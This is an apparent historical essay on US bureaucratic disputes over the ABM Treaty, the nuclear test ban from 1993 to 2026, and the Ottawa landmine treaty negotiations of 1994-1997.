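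Carlucci, who was about to replace Weinberger at the Pentagon, settled the matter with Congress in November. Under the deal, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*, the administration promised not to violate the narrow reading for a year, though the law did not endorse that reading. SDI got $3.9 billion of the $5.7 billion Reagan had asked for. The deal was close to the 1985 compromise, except that Reagan now needed Congress's agreement to end it early.

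Nunn also had leverage over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the administration was completing and Reagan badly wanted. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact* reported that Nunn threatened to hold it up by demanding its entire negotiating record unless the administration dropped its doctrine on reinterpretation. The Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 on the condition that the United States interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time. Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty. The condition did not apply to the ABM Treaty, but in adopting it the Senate rejected the theory behind the broad reading of that treaty.

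Shultz and Nitze could only warn Reagan that a sudden change in interpretation would have serious consequences. Congress could impose those consequences, and Nunn could check the legal adviser's work independently because, unlike the adviser, he did not answer to Reagan. Nunn's campaign also gave the diplomats their best argument inside the White House, because Reagan cared about funding SDI even though he cared little about the narrow reading.

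George H. W. Bush's administration maintained the legal claim but did not act on it. In a July 1993 letter, ACDA's acting director, Thomas Graham, told the Senate that the Clinton administration considered the narrow reading correct. The Pentagon was no longer an obstacle. Its new secretary, Les Aspin, had helped negotiate the 1987 deal as a congressman.

### The withdrawal

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and used the same powers against the treaty's defenders. Clinton was negotiating with Russia over how to distinguish the defences the treaty limited from those against shorter-range missiles. The defence act for 1996 withheld money for carrying out any such agreement unless the agreement met standards set by Congress or Congress approved it, and a separate law required any substantive change to the treaty to go through the treaty-making process. The Heritage Foundation's *The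 Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* cited both laws in urging senators to stop Clinton. Nunn had opposed an earlier version of the act, partly over missile defence, but he was now in the minority and left the Senate in January 1997. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

George W. Bush took office in 2001 intending to build a missile defence system. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, had attended the 1987 meetings as Carlucci's deputy. Powell supported missile defence but wanted to keep talking to Russia about an arrangement that would allow American tests. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War and wanted to withdraw. Most of what outsiders know about their disagreement comes from public statements and press accounts, which are weaker evidence than the 1987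 minutes. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and it ended on 13 June 2002.

Nunn had won an argument about what the treaty meant, but that could not stop a president from leaving it. Nunn himself had said in 1987 that the United States could legally build a missile shield if it withdrew. Bush did not ask the Senate to approve the withdrawal, and a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House who said he needed Congress's consent.

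Congress could still have refused to pay for the tests. In early September 2001 the Armed Services Committee, which Levin chaired by then, narrowly approved a provision to restrict missile defence activities that would violate the treaty. Levin dropped the provision after the attacks of 11 September to avoid a divisive fight over the defence bill. The United States began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and no treaty has limited its missile defences since.

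## The nuclear test ban from 1993 to 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids its members to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for a civilian purpose such as digging a canal. The United States debated the ban in two separate contests, first within the administration and then in the Senate. Between 1993 and 1995, President Bill Clinton's departments argued over whether the country should give up testing completely, and Clinton chose the strictest option. He later signed the treaty, but the Senate voted it down in October 1999, even though the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs had asked senators to approve it.

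### What "zero yield" means

In a nuclear weapon, ordinary explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until each splitting atom causes more than one other to split. The core is then supercritical, and the chain reaction grows very fast. In a full test, the reaction grows until the core blows itself apart. In a hydronuclear test, it releases too little energy to make the core explode "like a bomb", in the words of the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994). In a subcritical experiment, the explosives squeeze the plutonium, but the chain reaction never sustains itself.

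A zero-yield ban allows subcritical experiments and forbids all nuclear tests above that level, including hydronuclear tests. The United States held 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). The limit is physically clear, but compliance is hard to verify from a distance. In *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), Clinton admitted that existing monitoring systems would not detect very small tests with high confidence.

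### O'Leary and the fifteen tests

In 1992, before Clinton took office, Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more before 30 September 1996, and prohibited them after that unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly. The most recent American test had taken place on 23 September 1992.

In the spring of 1993, Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request to approve all 15 tests. Six were for Los Alamos and six for Livermore, the two Energy Department laboratories that design the explosive parts of American warheads, and three were for Britain. O'Leary surprised her staff by wanting to hear the arguments first. She invited, among others, the physicist Frank von Hippel, an opponent of testing who later worked in the Clinton White House. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), von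 Hippel recalled that he and a retired Livermore designer, Ray Kidder, doubted the technical case for the tests. The law allowed safety tests only to add a specific new safety feature to a warhead. The laboratories proposed just one, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already refused it. The laboratories also seemed to have no specific worry about the reliability of any weapon.

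Sidney Drell, the physicist who had advised Nitze on missile defence, wanted the tests because he thought the laboratory directors would not support a test ban in the Senate without them. Al Narath, who ran Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, offered O'Leary another way to get that support. As von Hippel remembers it, Narath said in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The result was the stockpile stewardship programme, which uses lasers, supercomputers and subcritical experiments to look after the warheads without exploding them.

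Von Hippel heard that when O'Leary took her conclusion to the National Security Council, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of state all opposed her. Clinton sided with her. If this second-hand account is right, the State Department began the test ban dispute on the Pentagon's side. Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July. He said more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but would undercut American efforts against proliferation and lead other countries to resume testing. He also threatened to prepare for new tests if another country broke the moratorium. China tested that October, but the United States did not resume testing.

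### Four pounds or 500 tons

Talks on the treaty began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The United States held that countries should be free to conduct hydronuclear tests with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT. According to ADST, Russia and France pushed for much higher limits, between 10 and 200 tons.

In January 1995 the administration dropped its demand for a clause that would have made it easy to leave the treaty after ten years. The ban now looked permanent, so senior Pentagon officials worried more about thousands of ageing weapons that nobody could ever test. They proposed that the treaty allow explosions of up to 500 tons, roughly 250,000 times the four-pound limit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Seeks to Resume Underground Nuclear Tests* (1995), officials wanted tests of about 300 tons to confirm that old weapons still worked as designed,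 and added a 200-ton margin because yields are hard to predict. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1995) said the aim was to test the weapons' fission triggers at partial yield, and warned that a treaty with such a loophole would look like a fraud to countries without nuclear weapons.

The officials had hoped to settle the matter quietly at a cabinet-level meeting in June. Instead the proposal reached the newspapers, and 24 senators, 22 of them Democrats, wrote to Clinton opposing further tests. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, sent the question back to lower-level officials for more study. One opponent of the Pentagon's plan told the Los Angeles Times that Lake had put the burden of proof on the Pentagon, though other officials denied that he had decided anything (*Nuclear Test Plan to Get Further Review*, 1995).

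The same newspaper reported that State, ACDA and O'Leary all sharply opposed the 500-ton tests. *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (Florick 1996) gives a different account of the last rounds of the debate, in which State sided with the Pentagon in favour of "low yield" experiments, while ACDA and Energy's headquarters wanted zero. Leo Florick was an Air Force officer who had worked on nuclear weapons in the Pentagon and disagreed with the zero-yield decision. The two accounts may be compatible, because he counted anything between four pounds and a kiloton (1,000 tons) as low yield. State could have opposed 500 tons and still preferred the existing American position of four pounds, or it could have changed its mind over the summer.

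| | The 500-ton proposal, June 1995 | Preference before the August decision |
|---|---|---|
| State | Against | Low yield, according to Florick |
| ACDA | Against | Zero |
| Energy's leaders | Against | Zero |
| Weapons laboratories | Not reported | Low yield, according to Florick; the directors then assured Clinton that they could manage without tests |
| Secretary of defense | Undecided | Zero with stockpile stewardship, by his own account |
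| Joint Chiefs | Not reported | Accepted zero with safeguards, according to the secretary |
| Other senior Pentagon officials | For | Low yield, according to Florick |

Scientific advice weakened the case for even the smallest tests. JASON, a group of independent scientists who consult for the Energy and Defense departments, had reported in 1994 that hydronuclear tests were probably unnecessary. Its new study reached the administration at the start of August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests*, the scientists found that hydronuclear tests were not needed and that larger ones were not essential, as long as the government monitored the weapons as they aged and could still refurbish them. They also concluded that the weapons the country planned to keep were safe and reliable and that engineers had corrected past faults. *White Paper on the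 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a pro-treaty collection by Bunn, Drell and colleagues (2000), quotes the finding that the country could accept a ban "of unending duration".

William Perry, the secretary of defense, described his own reasoning on 11 August, the day Clinton announced the decision. As Porth (1995), in *Safe, Reliable Nuclear Stockpile Is U.S. Goal, Perry Says*, reported, he had considered four options:

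- no yield at all, with stockpile stewardship
- tiny yields, including some hydronuclear tests
- low yields of up to about one kiloton
- full-scale tests

After consulting the Joint Chiefs, the laboratories and others, he decided that low-yield tests would have limited value and that stewardship would be adequate for most contingencies. He had made his recommendation to Clinton the week before.

*US backs end to nuclear testing* (Cornwell, 1995) says instead that Clinton overruled his Pentagon advisers. Perry's account calls for some caution, because he had good reason to show a united front once the president had decided. But he had not endorsed the 500-ton proposal in June, when his officials were pressing him to support it. Clinton may well have overruled those officials after Perry had turned them down.

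The diplomats' best argument was that only a total ban could be negotiated. In his August letter to Boris Yeltsin, in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026), Clinton objected that a treaty with Russia's proposed ten-ton limit would not be truly comprehensive. Countries without nuclear weapons would refuse to sign a treaty that let only the nuclear powers test, and if everyone could test, countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use the exception to develop weapons. Some governments also complained that a four-pound limit would give the United States an advantage. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had agreed to extend it indefinitely and to finish a test ban by 1996, so there was little time to bargain over thresholds. John Holum, the director of ACDA, said zero "makes the test ban negotiable, because it treats all countries the same".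 The day before Clinton's announcement, France had endorsed a total ban that would take effect once it finished its last tests.

ACDA got the option it wanted, but it had unusually strong allies. The Energy Department ran the laboratories, so when O'Leary said the tests were unnecessary, the Pentagon could not dismiss her as a diplomat without knowledge of warheads. JASON supported her on the technical question. State's role is much less certain, and State may have opposed the strictest option in both 1993 and August 1995.

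### The six safeguards

Clinton attached six safeguards to the decision. The International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, a State Department text, gives the full wording. In short, the United States would:

1. run the stockpile stewardship programme, with continuing experiments, to maintain high confidence in the weapons
2. maintain modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
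3. keep the basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind it
4. continue research on better ways to monitor the treaty
5. keep developing its intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons
6. be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy reported that they could no longer certify a weapon type they considered critical

The idea of tying a test ban to safeguards came from the military. The Joint Chiefs had made their support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 conditional on four safeguards (Medalia 2009, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*), the most important of which was an aggressive programme of underground tests. By 1995 the Chiefs were giving up underground tests, so the stewardship programme took their place.

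The sixth safeguard probably mattered most to a cautious officer. It tied the treaty to a new annual certification of the weapons, on which the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces would advise the two secretaries. None of these officials could force a president to test, but a president who ignored a warning from both secretaries would have had to explain why to Congress.

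In return, the administration got the Joint Chiefs' public support. Perry announced on 11 August that the Chiefs agreed that stewardship with safeguards would protect the stockpile well enough, and by 1998 four former chairmen had backed the treaty. The laboratories also benefited. Von Hippel writes that Robert Bell of the NSC staff made the White House budget office give the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year and let the laboratories decide how to spend much of it. Livermore got a $3.5 billion laser facility, which helped it survive when some officials thought the country no longer needed two design laboratories. Florick suspected that O'Leary's department had changed its position on testing partly to secure an estimated $70 billion over 20 years.

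India blocked the finished treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Before it can take effect, 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors at the time, including the United States, must ratify it.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

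Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a tool against proliferation, and his committee held no hearing on it for two years. In the summer of 1999 the treaty's supporters began to press for a hearing. Its opponents, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, had been quietly collecting commitments to vote no, and 34 would be enough to defeat it.

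The Democrats did not know about this campaign. In late September, Joseph Biden prepared a non-binding resolution that called for hearings and a vote by March 2000. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, responded by offering a vote within about a week. Democratic leaders got a few more days and accepted, partly because they thought that more years of inaction could do as much harm as a defeat. Accepting was a serious mistake. The Senate set the date by unanimous consent, so a few determined senators could block any change to it.

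Committees held their hearings in the first week of October, and floor debate started on the 8th. The Foreign Relations Committee spent one day on the treaty. According to Bunn and colleagues, it had held 11 days of hearings on the 1963 treaty and 23 on the INF Treaty. By 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote until the next Congress. Some of the senators who had not signed refused, and on 13 October the treaty failed by 48 votes to 51. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present". All but four of the 54 or so Republicans voted no, as did the Senate's one independent.

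William Cohen, the secretary of defense and a former Republican senator, and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Armed Services Committee on 6 October that they supported ratifying the treaty with the safeguards.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories did more harm to the treaty the next day. They said that long-term funding for stewardship was uncertain and that some of its tools would not be ready until the middle of the next decade, so nobody could guarantee that it would succeed. Paul Robinson of Sandia added that tests below one kiloton could be useful for certain kinds of weapon. On 8 October the directors said in a joint statement that they were "confident" a fully supported programme could maintain the deterrent without testing. Many senators had already heard the directors' earlier doubts, and they had less than a week to compare those with the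 joint statement.

### The objections and the replies

Most senators who voted no said they did not trust stewardship to replace testing, because it was unproven and the big Livermore laser was late and over budget. They also disliked a ban with no end date, and some thought Clinton should have held out for ten years. Supporters replied that the laboratories had already certified the weapons three times without tests and that the sixth safeguard let a president leave the treaty if a serious fault appeared. Kyl said the government was already doing what the safeguards required and that they would not make the treaty any better or worse, even though the Senate had added them to the resolution as binding conditions.

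Later experience has mostly favoured the supporters. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without periodic tests. Von Hippel wrote in 2019 that the annual reviews had continued to certify every weapon type and found no need for explosive tests. Some senators had demanded a guarantee that this would always be true, which neither finding provides.

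The verification dispute was partly about how small an explosion monitors had to be able to detect. Opponents wanted to catch every explosion, while supporters wanted to catch any test big enough to matter militarily and admitted that tiny ones might escape detection. The treaty's monitoring network was to have 321 facilities, with instruments to record tremors and underwater or atmospheric sound, or to sample the air for radioactive material. Its designers expected it to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and much smaller ones in some places.

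Lott's main worry was decoupling, in which a country sets off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Citing a CIA scientist, he said a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like a one-kiloton test. The Seismological Society of America and the American Geophysical Union had jointly rejected this kind of claim a few days earlier. They said that the method required extraordinary skill, that only countries with long testing experience could hope to use it, and that it was credible only for yields of a few kilotons at most. According to Bunn and colleagues, no senator challenged the decoupling claims in the debate.

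Supporters also doubted that a country could gain much by cheating with tests small enough to hide. Russia and China already had hydrogen bombs, and a country new to nuclear weapons would struggle to learn from a very small explosion. This was a reasonable answer to the military worry, but it did not address the complaint that the United States would keep its word while others secretly broke theirs. Clinton had chosen a limit of zero because other countries would accept it, but it was also the hardest limit to verify. Florick had argued in 1996 that the difficulty of verification made a total ban too risky. He also warned that a Republican Senate might reject the treaty, mainly because it would stop the United States from testing its own weapons to check them.

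### Why this was not a Pentagon victory

The leaders of both the State Department and the Pentagon wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so its defeat does not count as a Pentagon win over the State Department. The best-known defence officials who opposed it had left office. Six former secretaries of defense who had served Republican presidents signed a letter against the treaty on 6 October. They included Caspar Weinberger, Frank Carlucci and Donald Rumsfeld. Melvin Laird, who had asked for the review that ended the biological weapons programme, also signed, as did James Schlesinger, who had argued for the tests at O'Leary's meeting in 1993.

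The senators used many of the same arguments as the Pentagon officials who had lost in 1995. But those officials had wanted a treaty that permitted small tests, and the vote left the United States with no treaty and still not testing. Partisanship and bad management explain the result better than Pentagon influence does. Clinton had recently survived impeachment and was occupied with the war in Kosovo. His administration had won the support of former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, laboratory directors and allies in 1998, then did little to build on it in the Senate. The safeguards had persuaded the Joint Chiefs to endorse the treaty, but their endorsement was not enough to win two-thirds of the senators.

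Later presidents kept the moratorium without ratifying the treaty. George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification, and in 2007 his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, restated that position and said she could not guarantee the moratorium either. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never asked for a vote. His defense secretary, Robert Gates, thought the country should probably ratify if verification was adequate. The treaty has not taken effect. By 2019, 36 of the 44 countries that must ratify it had done so, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

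### Trump's instruction on testing

In late October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing nuclear weapons and regularly does so without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the question. On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Outside experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) worried that full tests would benefit other countries more than the United States, because rivals would also resume testing and could catch up on nuclear knowledge.

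Since then, the State Department's arms control officials have made the strongest public case for testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, said in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. According to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report, the treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether China had tested. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, one of DiNanno's assistant secretaries, said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere. Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, also quotes him as saying that future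 talks might cover testing and verification.

On 24 March DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that he did not rule out underground explosions. He said that secret Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it did not test. Both countries deny the charge. In 1999 warnings of muffled tests and unequal compliance came mainly from the treaty's opponents in the Senate, while the State Department defended the treaty.

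If "equal basis" means matching very small secret tests, the administration could end up close to the hydronuclear option that Clinton gave up in 1995. Trump would probably not need to repeal the 1992 law first, because its ban on tests after September 1996 applied only until another country tested, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. The moratorium therefore depends mainly on what the president decides and whether Congress will pay for a test.

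As of early October 2026, there were no reports of an American explosive nuclear test. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States had blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test and learn how to detect one. On 6 October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a* that the administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

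## The Ottawa landmine treaty from 1994 to 1998

In September 1997 President Clinton refused to sign a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. The Joint Chiefs had agreed to his decision to give up nuclear tests in August 1995, but they opposed this treaty. Clinton had called for the elimination of these mines in 1994, and Madeleine Albright, his secretary of state since January 1997, wanted it too. His refusal was a clearer defeat for the State Department than anything in the disputes over biological weapons and nuclear tests. But the department had come late to the idea of a ban, and its negotiators spent 1995 and the first months of 1996 working for much weaker rules.

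### The mines and the military case for them

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close. Most mines in the ground in the 1990s had no timer and could stay live for decades. They killed or maimed about 25,000 people a year, many of them farmers and children in countries such as Angola and Cambodia, often long after the fighting had ended.

Outside Korea, American forces relied almost entirely on self-destructing mines, which usually blow up within 48 hours. A commander can use them to blunt an attack and then counterattack over the same ground. Clinton (1997) said in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* that the military had tested thousands of these mines and only one had gone off late, by an hour.

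A mixed system combines antitank mines with self-destructing antipersonnel mines. Antitank mines respond to vehicles, so enemy soldiers could clear them on foot if the antipersonnel mines didn't keep the soldiers away. A ban on antipersonnel mines would therefore also ban part of the American antitank system, and this caused much of the trouble in 1997.

*Influence and Outcome* (Chester 1999), a master's thesis by a student the Army had sent to graduate school, gives the fullest account of the dispute up to May 1996. Chester explains that under American doctrine, ground forces use mines to steer an enemy in a chosen direction, break up its formations and deny it land that they have too few troops to defend. He thought this made mines harder to give up than nuclear or biological weapons. A country with 1,000 nuclear warheads loses little by cutting to 500, but a ground commander with half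 as many mines has a weaker position.

The Pentagon's main example was Korea. About 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, and Seoul is only 27 miles from the demilitarised zone between the two countries. The Pentagon claimed only that mines would slow an invasion until the defenders could bring up reinforcements and other weapons. William Perry, the secretary of defense, said in April 1996 that thousands of soldiers and tens of thousands of civilians would die if a war were fought there without the mines.

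Clinton added that the Korean mines were in clearly marked fields, far from any village. But the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* cites Pentagon officials as saying that the American mines were in warehouses near the border and that troops would plant them only if an invasion looked imminent. Clinton may have been describing South Korea's minefields. Either way, a treaty that banned stockpiling as well as use would have taken away the American mines.

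### Albright's letter and the Chiefs' review

Congress acted on landmines before President Clinton did. In 1992 Bobby Muller of Vietnam Veterans of America, which was fitting Cambodian mine victims with artificial legs, asked Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont for help. Leahy got Congress to stop American exports of antipersonnel mines for a year and then for three more. On 26 September 1994 Clinton asked the UN General Assembly for an agreement to reduce the number and availability of the mines, calling this a first step towards their "eventual elimination".

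The State Department did not take this as an instruction to seek a ban. Its January 1995 report, *Hidden Killers*, blamed the crisis on indiscriminate use and held up American practice as the standard for other countries. It also dismissed Leahy's export moratorium as having little practical effect. That autumn the department took similar ideas to Vienna, where members of the convention on conventional weapons (CCW) were reviewing its rules on mines. The Americans wanted to extend the rules to civil wars, make all mines detectable, and require self-destruct mechanisms on mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, but they did not propose a ban. When Clinton spoke at the UN again in October 1995, he mentioned landmines in only one clause of a sentence about other weapons.

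Meanwhile Leahy was trying to stop American forces from using the mines. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected in a letter to members of a House committee. He argued that Leahy's bill would in effect prohibit every self-destructing system, because these systems combined antitank and antipersonnel mines. Congress still passed a one-year moratorium on use, to begin in February 1999, and Clinton signed it early in 1996.

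By then the military had its own reasons to worry about mines. American troops had gone to Bosnia in December 1995, and their commanders feared the hundreds of thousands of mines buried there. Albright, then ambassador to the UN, visited Angola and was shaken by the injuries she saw. In early March 1996 she wrote to Clinton, Perry and Shalikashvili that current policy would not get rid of the mines in their lifetimes, and asked for a change. Muller said Albright told him that Clinton wrote "I agree with you" in the margin.

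A supporter of the ban leaked her letter to the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page on 17 March. The article also revealed that Shalikashvili had ordered the Joint Chiefs to review their opposition to a ban. He had seen what mines did to Kurdish civilians in Iraq after the Gulf War, and a senior Pentagon official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate all anti-personnel landmines". The heads of the Army and the Marine Corps, Dennis Reimer and Charles Krulak, fought hardest to keep at least some of the mines. The Navy and the Air Force used these mines little and had less reason to object.

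Timothy Connolly, the boldest official quoted in the article, was a former Army captain and the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon's office for special operations. His office wanted an immediate ban on antipersonnel mines, including self-destructing ones, except in a few places such as the South Korean border. Speaking on the record, he compared the mines to chemical weapons and predicted that governments would eventually outlaw them for the same reason. A month later the Pentagon told him to pack his belongings and leave by five o'clock. A senior defence official cited only "policy disagreements".

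Michael Matheson, the State Department's chief negotiator, was much more cautious than Connolly. He led the American delegation to the second part of the CCW conference, which opened in Geneva in late April. He said beforehand that he did not think the conference could achieve total elimination and that he was pursuing "more limited objectives". He was probably right about the conference. Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reports that only four countries there supported language calling for a complete ban. But Matheson's instructions did not call for one either. The conference adopted most of what the Americans had proposed in Vienna, and the new rules largely matched what American forces were already doing.

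### The retired officers and the policy of May 1996

On 3 April 1996 the *New York Times* printed an open letter to Clinton, sponsored by Muller's organisation and signed by 14 retired generals and admirals. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander in the Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and John Galvin, a former NATO commander. They asked Clinton to lead an effort for a total and permanent international ban, which they called "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". They argued that armed forces had enough other weapons to do without antipersonnel mines.

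In the letter, the officers answered the charge that a ban would endanger American troops, with better credentials than any diplomat. The letter was less useful on the questions that later divided Washington from other governments. The officers wrote that a ban would not affect antitank mines, or Claymores, which a soldier sets off by command. They did not mention that the American antitank systems contained antipersonnel mines, and they did not discuss Korea.

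Shalikashvili told the *Washington Post* that he too wanted to end the use of mines that were tearing limbs off children, but that he also had to think about young Americans who might die on a future battlefield if they didn't have mines.

In mid-April the Pentagon and the NSC staff recommended that the United States give up all antipersonnel mines in 2010 and those without a self-destruct mechanism within five years. Until then, the military wanted exceptions for Korea, the Persian Gulf and the rescue of downed aircrew. Leahy called the proposal "totally unacceptable", and a *Washington Post* editorial described the date as almost laughable.

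The Chiefs' review found surprisingly little attachment to the mines. A Defense Department official told the *New York Times* that few people in the Pentagon had worried about a moratorium, except in discussions of Korea and, to a much lesser extent, the Gulf. Even so, the next version of the proposal, which reached Clinton on 10 May, dropped the 2010 end date for self-destructing mines. Campaigners had already attacked that date as too late.

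Clinton announced the policy on 16 May. The United States would immediately stop using mines without a self-destruct mechanism and destroy them by the end of 1999, apart from those it needed for Korea and for training. It could keep using self-destructing mines until an international agreement outlawed them, and it would pursue such an agreement. The Pentagon would look for alternatives, and from 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would report each year on whether the military still needed the exceptions.

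| Weapon | American policy from May 1996 | Ottawa treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism | Banned, except in Korea and for training | Banned, except for a few to train mine clearers |
| Self-destructing antipersonnel mines | Allowed until an international ban | Banned |
| Antipersonnel mines in mixed systems | Allowed until an international ban | Banned |
| Antitank mines alone | Allowed | Allowed |
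| Claymores set off by command | Allowed | Allowed |

Leahy dismissed this as the Pentagon's old policy under a new name. That was a little unfair, because the United States later destroyed more than three million mines. But most of the mines it planned to use in future wars were self-destructing, and the policy set no date for giving those up. General Jones attended the announcement and supported the result, but at least one other signatory of the April letter, Henry Emerson, refused to attend in protest.

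### Geneva or Ottawa

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, took the question out of the CCW. He invited governments to write a complete ban and return to Ottawa to sign it in December 1997. Countries that opposed the idea could stay away but not veto it.

By then the United States also officially wanted a ban. In November Albright introduced a UN resolution calling for an agreement to prohibit the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US statements on landmines* (1996). The argument in Washington was now about where to negotiate the agreement and how fast.

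On 17 January 1997 Clinton chose to pursue a landmine ban through the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that had negotiated the test ban treaty. In his directive, the White House's *Antipersonnel Landmines (APL)* (1997), he told officials to speak well of the Ottawa process and not to discourage anyone from joining it, but to make clear that the United States could not accept its timetable. He also made the export moratorium permanent and capped the stockpile at its existing size. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek a Ban on Land Mines* described the decision as a middle course between a Pentagon reluctant to give up the weapon and a State Department eager to reduce casualties.

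Robert Bell of the NSC staff defended the choice. Russia, China and other big producers belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, and Bell expected them to ignore an Ottawa treaty, so he argued that it would not reduce the supply of the mines that were killing civilians. He said that if he was wrong and the Canadians won over Russia and China, the United States would be the first to congratulate them.

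Critics replied that the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so the same producers could block a ban there. Many of its members also wanted talks on nuclear disarmament first, which the United States strongly opposed. In June 1997, 164 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Clinton that a treaty could be effective without China and the other holdouts. Wurst cited the precedent of China and France, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than two decades after it was written. Every country that signed at Ottawa would also stop buying mines, which would shrink the market for producers outside the treaty.

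The critics were right about Geneva. By the summer, the Conference on Disarmament there had not even agreed on an agenda for the year. On 26 June it appointed an Australian diplomat to consult its members about a possible mandate for talks, and the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus. That same week, 97 governments meeting in Brussels, including 13 of NATO's 16 members, pledged to finish the Ottawa treaty by December. The United States attended as an observer, so it could not negotiate.

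ACDA still defended the slower route in public. Ralph Earle, its deputy director, told the Conference on Disarmament on 31 July that more than half of its members, including the United States, had not joined the Brussels declaration. He admitted that a treaty negotiated in Geneva would take longer, but said it could include the producers and exporters. Earle was presenting the president's policy, so his speech is poor evidence of what the agency had recommended in private.

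Clinton's directive had provided for a review in late June if the Geneva talks made no progress. One option was to work with the Canadians on a version of the Ottawa process that the United States could join. But the directive suggested using that process to sign an export ban and a cap on stockpiles, both of which the United States had already adopted on its own. Even the fallback plan did not include signing a full ban in December.

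### The demands at Oslo

The administration began another policy review in July, and in August Clinton sent negotiators to the final talks in Oslo. They arrived when the treaty was nearly finished. Changing the draft required a two-thirds majority of the participating governments, all of which had already committed to a ban. The draft also prohibited reservations, which are statements that exempt a country from part of a treaty. The United States therefore could not sign and then claim an exception for Korea.

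In his speech on 17 September, Clinton said the United States had asked for a transition period to develop substitutes for antipersonnel mines, including those in Korea, and for permission to keep its mixed antitank systems. Press accounts present Korea as a separate demand and disagree about how long that exception would have lasted. Clinton mentioned 2006 as the date under negotiation. Time reported that the American proposal would in effect have allowed the mines in Korea for 19 more years, a figure that may include the ten years the treaty gave its members to clear existing minefields.

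The draft was particularly awkward for a country that expected to fight in Korea. A member could withdraw on a year's notice, but if it was at war when the year ended, it remained bound until the war was over. An American president who joined the treaty could not count on regaining the right to use mines after a North Korean attack.

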